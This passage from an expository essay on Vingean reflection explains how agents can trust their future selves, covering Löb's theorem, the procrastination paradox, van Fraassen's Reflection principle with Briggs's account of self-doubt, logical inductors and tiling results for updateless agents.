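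Vingean reflection is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincing characters much cleverer than himself. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves. But as the reference entry *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), discuss AI systems that improve themselves. Such a system would have to reason reliably about later versions that may be far more intelligent than it is.

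A sequential planner trusts its later choices because it has calculated all of them. Standard Bayesian decision theory similarly assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that for such an agent, knowing that its future actions will be rational is the same as knowing which actions they will be. An agent with limited computing power needs a more general reason to trust its future choices.

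### What an agent that relies on proof cannot approve

An agent might trust its later self on the basis of proof. Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal, and its later self follows the same rule. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that sharing this rule is not enough for the agent to trust whatever its later self decides to do. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which also keeps the agent in Troll Bridge from crossing.

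Let T be a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P\to P),\text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Anyone who trusts T would accept this for every P, but T itself can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

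1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Add the assumption that P is false, and call the enlarged system T′.
2. T′ then proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. T′ has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. Since T contradicts the assumption that P is false, T proves P.

Now give the swimmer a chart showing a thousand routes between the islands. Checking a route takes a long calculation, which the swimmer plans to do once it is in the water. It will take a route only if T proves that the route is safe. Let S be the statement "if I take this route, I will arrive". To approve jumping, the swimmer on the shore has to reason as follows:

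1. If I take a route, I will have proved S for that route.
2. Whatever I prove in T is true.
3. So whichever route I take, I will arrive.

The second step requires □S → S for every route the swimmer might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given route only if it also proves S for that route. The swimmer would therefore have to check every route before jumping, which it wanted to leave until later.

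It can't even ignore the dangerous routes. The swimmer would never take one, because T has no proof that it is safe. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that T lacks a particular proof would also prove that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

A stronger proof system allows only a limited number of handovers. If the swimmer on the shore reasons in T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can approve a later self that reasons in T. That later self can't approve another one that also reasons in T. Ten such assumptions, each about the system below it, allow ten handovers, but each handover weakens the agent's reasoning. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* mentions another approach, in which the agent proves that an action is safe only up to a fixed depth of reasoning. This fails when the later self has to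 reason more deeply.

The swimmer stays ashore because it can't prove that its later reasoning will be sound, not because it overestimates the probability of sinking. It may not assign probabilities at all. An observer would see the same behaviour as in the original sink-or-swim problem, but this swimmer could watch itself swim a hundred times and still lack the proof.

### The button that never gets pressed

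Letting the agent trust all its later proofs creates the opposite problem. In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button at least once and doesn't mind when. At each step, it presses the button unless it can prove that it will press it at some later step. If it trusts its later proofs, it can reason:

1. At the next step, I will either press the button or leave it.
2. If I press it, the task is done.
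3. If I leave it, I will have proved that I will press it later still. I trust that proof, so I will press it later still.
4. Either way, I will press the button after this step, so I don't need to press it now.

The agent can make the same argument at every step, so it never presses the button. Its belief that it will press the button later is false, but no finite delay contradicts this belief. Demski and Garrabrant say that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove falsehoods without contradicting themselves.

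An agent that reasons in an ordinary consistent system presses the button at once. To prove that it will press later, it would have to prove that at some later step it will find no proof of a still later press. That would again prove the system's own consistency, which the system cannot do. The same limit that kept the swimmer from approving its later choices keeps this agent from postponing the task forever.

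Planners that use expected rewards can make the same mistake. If pressing is worth 1 and V is the value of having the button still to press, then

$$V=\max(1,\gamma V)$$

With γ = 0.9, the only solution is V = 1. Waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent presses. Without discounting (γ = 1), waiting also seems to be worth 1, even if the agent always waits and receives nothing. The earlier proof that an exact self-model makes an agent optimal relied on γ being below 1.

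A little self-distrust can also help. Suppose there is no discounting and the button pays n/(n + 1) if the agent first presses it at step n, so the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on. A sequential planner always finds that some later press is worth more, so it never presses and gets no reward. Now suppose a one-step planner forecasts at every step that it will press at the next step with probability 0.99 and otherwise never will. It waits while the reward is growing quickly. At step 9, pressing and waiting are worth the same, so it may press then. Otherwise it presses at step 10, when pressing is worth 10/11, or about 0.909, and waiting is worth 0.99 × 11/12, or about 0.908. Its doubt makes it give up only a small part of the possible reward.

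Any general account of self-trust has to avoid both problems. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which look for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

### Deferring to one's later opinions

Most decisions don't rest on proof. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of self-trust for people who hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. Let Cr₀ be someone's present probabilities and Cr₁ her probabilities at a later time. His Reflection principle says that for any statement A and any number r,

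$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r\big)=r$$

An agent should treat her later self as an expert. If she learned only that she would later assign a probability of 0.8 to a proposition, she should assign it 0.8 now. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or 0.4, she should be at 0.6 now.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair to a person when she makes them but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose someone is going to a party and gives herself a 0.5 chance of drinking too much. If she does, she will be 0.9 confident at midnight that she is fit to drive. She knows this now, and gives herself only a 0.3 chance of being fit in that case, so she violates Reflection. A bookmaker can offer her three bets:

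| Bet | Confident at midnight and fit | Confident at midnight but unfit | Not confident at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the party, she sells a ticket for 0.3 that pays 1 if she is fit, cancelled if she isn't confident | −0.7 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Before the party, she makes an even bet that she will be confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| At midnight, if she is confident, she buys the same kind of ticket for 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | no bet |
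| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

She loses 0.3 whatever happens. But following Reflection would be absurd, because she would have to be confident now that she could drive safely after drinking too much.

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) collects similar counterexamples. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who expects to take it shouldn't start believing that she can fly.

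In William Talbott's example of forgetting, a man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He expects that he will later forget this meal and remember only that he has spaghetti on one evening in ten. His probability for having eaten spaghetti on this evening will then be 0.1, even though he can now see it on his plate.

People can also have reason to doubt their later opinions even when their memory works perfectly. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the trip with memories of mountains. The traveller finds himself on the mountain path, so he knows how the coin landed. When he arrives, his memories of the mountains will be genuine, but he won't be able to tell that they are, and his probability for having come that way will fall to 0.5.

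### Self-doubt without incoherence

Briggs keeps Reflection but restricts it to people who are certain both that they will conditionalise on new evidence (update by Bayes' rule) and that the evidence will be true. With some further idealisations, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present beliefs, the restricted principle follows from the ordinary laws of probability. The partygoer and the man with the spaghetti don't meet the first condition, and someone who thinks LSQ works by making her believe false evidence doesn't meet the second.

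Few people are completely certain of either thing, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r\big)=r-D_r$$

The correction D is the amount by which the person expects her later probability to exceed what her evidence would support. In one of Briggs's examples, adapted from Patrick Maher, a magician claims to know how a coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, your evidence supports a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for heads. Your later probability will be 1, so D is 0.05. For the man eating spaghetti, D is about −0.9, because he expects his later probability to be far too low.

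A person can't use this formula to work out how much to distrust herself. As Briggs acknowledges, it follows from the laws of probability and holds for any D calculated from the person's own beliefs. Someone with an unreasonably low opinion of her future judgment satisfies it just as well as someone with an accurate one.

Briggs then explains why the Dutch book doesn't show that the partygoer is irrational. Incoherent beliefs support bets that lose in every possible world. If the partygoer stays sober, she has made only the first two bets and loses 0.3. But if she had become drunk, confident and unfit to drive, the same two bets would have won her 0.6. They guarantee a loss only when combined with the third bet, which she would accept if drunk.

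Her beliefs are therefore consistent, even though she suspects that she will later violate the rules for updating beliefs. Briggs calls this self-doubt and argues that it need not be a flaw. Actually violating the rules would make her incoherent over time, but suspecting that she will violate them does not, and the suspicion may be correct.

Christensen drew the broader conclusion that a person's beliefs at different times need not agree any more than two different people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or reason over time without some consistency between earlier and later beliefs. Conditionalising provides enough consistency while still allowing people to change their minds.

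Briggs also discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's case of a person who expects to make errors but still obeys Reflection. "Rational Joe" knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence, but he expects to overestimate its strength as much as he underestimates it, so D is zero on average. A one-step planner's errors don't cancel out, because with a correct environment model they never raise its values above the optimal ones.

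Briggs's argument defends the swimmer's consistency, but not the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose the swimmer gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming if it jumps. It expects that, once in the water, it will become certain either that it will swim (with probability 0.4) or that it will sink (with probability 0.6). Its expected later forecast is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, the same as its present one, so it satisfies Reflection. It still stays ashore, although it would in fact have swum if it had jumped.

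### A later self that has only thought for longer

Reflection concerns people who expect new evidence, but an agent can also expect its opinions to improve simply because it will have had more time to calculate. As *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* notes, in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying on proof alone. A logical inductor can give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7, then revise that probability as it computes more.

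A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the inductor sets each day's prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It therefore has to correct any pattern in its prices that such a strategy could exploit forever.

One consequence is a self-trust property. Let φ be a mathematical statement, n today and m a later day, and let C be 1 if the inductor's probability for φ on day m will be above p, and 0 otherwise. Then

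$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\varphi\cdot C\right]\gtrsim p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\left[C\right]$$

Here φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left vanishes as n grows. Suppose the inductor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that next month it will give φ a probability above 0.9. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to this happening and φ also being true. Dividing by 0.5 gives a conditional probability for φ of at least about 0.9, so the inductor defers to its later opinion much as Reflection requires. If it regularly priced φ below the price it expected later, traders could profit by buying early and selling later.

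The inductor does this without calculating its later opinion or having to prove that its later reasoning is sound. The property therefore provides a form of Vingean reflection for beliefs. It needs no exception for drugs or forgetting, because the later inductor is the same algorithm after more computation. A robot whose memory suffers radiation damage would still need such exceptions.

The guarantee has three limits:

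- It is asymptotic, so it doesn't say how well the inductor trusts itself on any particular day. It also covers only sequences of statements that a program can generate efficiently.
- The boundary at p has to be slightly blurred, with C rising gradually from 0 to 1. A sharp boundary would cause trouble with statements such as "my probability for this sentence will be below one half", much as sharp answers do for reflective oracles.
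- If the inductor gives C a probability close to 0, both sides of the inequality are close to 0, and it says almost nothing about what the inductor believes given C.

An agent can trust its later beliefs without trusting its later actions. The swimmer may be sure that it will judge the currents better in the water than from the shore, yet doubt that it will act on that judgment. Its later self might want something else, or radiation might change its actions.

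Even an agent whose beliefs fully determine its actions can have this problem. To choose well, it needs accurate estimates of what would follow from each action it might take. If it uses a logical inductor, these estimates are prices in a betting market. Bets on what would follow from an action are cancelled if the agent doesn't take it, so traders can't profit from correcting a wrong price. The agent can therefore keep a wrong estimate for an action it never takes, as Self-AIXI can.

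### Trust as having no wish to change the later self

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider actions directly in *Understanding Trust*. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles on a floor. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski asks more broadly when one intelligence can trust another.

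Under the definition, mistaken self-distrust can also make an agent overvalue commitment devices. Suppose someone offers the swimmer a device that would force it to swim once it was in the water. A swimmer that gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming values an ordinary jump at 0.4, staying at 0.5 and a jump with the device at 1. It would give up as much as 0.5 in value to get the device, even though it would swim without it once it was in the water.

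An agent can also want to bind a later self that shares its goals and is good at reasoning. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives the agent $100 if the coin lands tails, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the agent sees heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. Such an agent would want to modify its later self before the toss, and its distrust of that self would be warranted.

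Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced, avoids this conflict. It tells the agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so the agent pays. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* describes the usual argument for this approach, which is that if an agent with another decision theory would want to become updateless, its designers should have built it that way from the start.

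In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. The agent could have included any behaviour produced by a modification in its original policy. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a separate later decision. They argue that a powerful agent couldn't plan this way and would have to work some things out as situations arose.

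The other version chooses one action at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows which press it is making and how the payments work. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press green with probability p, then green is worth 10p dollars and red is worth 5(1 − p), so it presses green only if p is above 1/3. If p is 0.3, green is worth $3 and red is worth $3.50, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5 instead of $10.

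The agent correctly expected its other self to press red, so its distrust wasn't mistaken. But each self presses red only because it expects the other to. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game and gives an example of a stable pattern in which they keep punishing each other. The paper conjectures that selves could avoid this by adopting a common identity, which would amount to declaring that they trust one another.

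For the version that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues first prove that the agent won't want to modify itself if it has no such coordination problems. They criticise this result too, because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Wyeth made much the same complaint about the off-policy condition in Self-AIXI's convergence theorem.

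They then replace the assumption with a narrower one, which they call "faith in joint argmax". It requires the agent to expect that leaving a later choice to its own maximising will turn out at least as well as fixing any particular action now. Like Wyeth's self-trust condition, it concerns the rule the later self will use, not the action it will select.

A jump is worth 1 to the swimmer if its next action is fixed as "swim". The swimmer therefore has faith in joint argmax only if it also values "jump, then do whatever looks best" at 1. If it is only 90 per cent sure that swimming will look best, and sinking is worth 0, it values the jump at 0.9, which is 0.1 less than faith requires. It would then give up as much as 0.1 in value to have its later choice fixed in advance.

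*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines shortfalls of this kind. The theorem that Demski and colleagues base on the assumption requires an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and so knows what it will choose when it maximises later. If the agent's knowledge is off by ε, the conclusion is off by the same ε. Small doubts therefore give the agent only a small incentive to modify itself, but the incentive disappears only if ε shrinks to zero.

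Experience may not reduce this forecasting error. A swimmer that buys the device will cross safely every morning without finding out whether it would have chosen to swim. Ali's Planner is in the same position when she commits every day.
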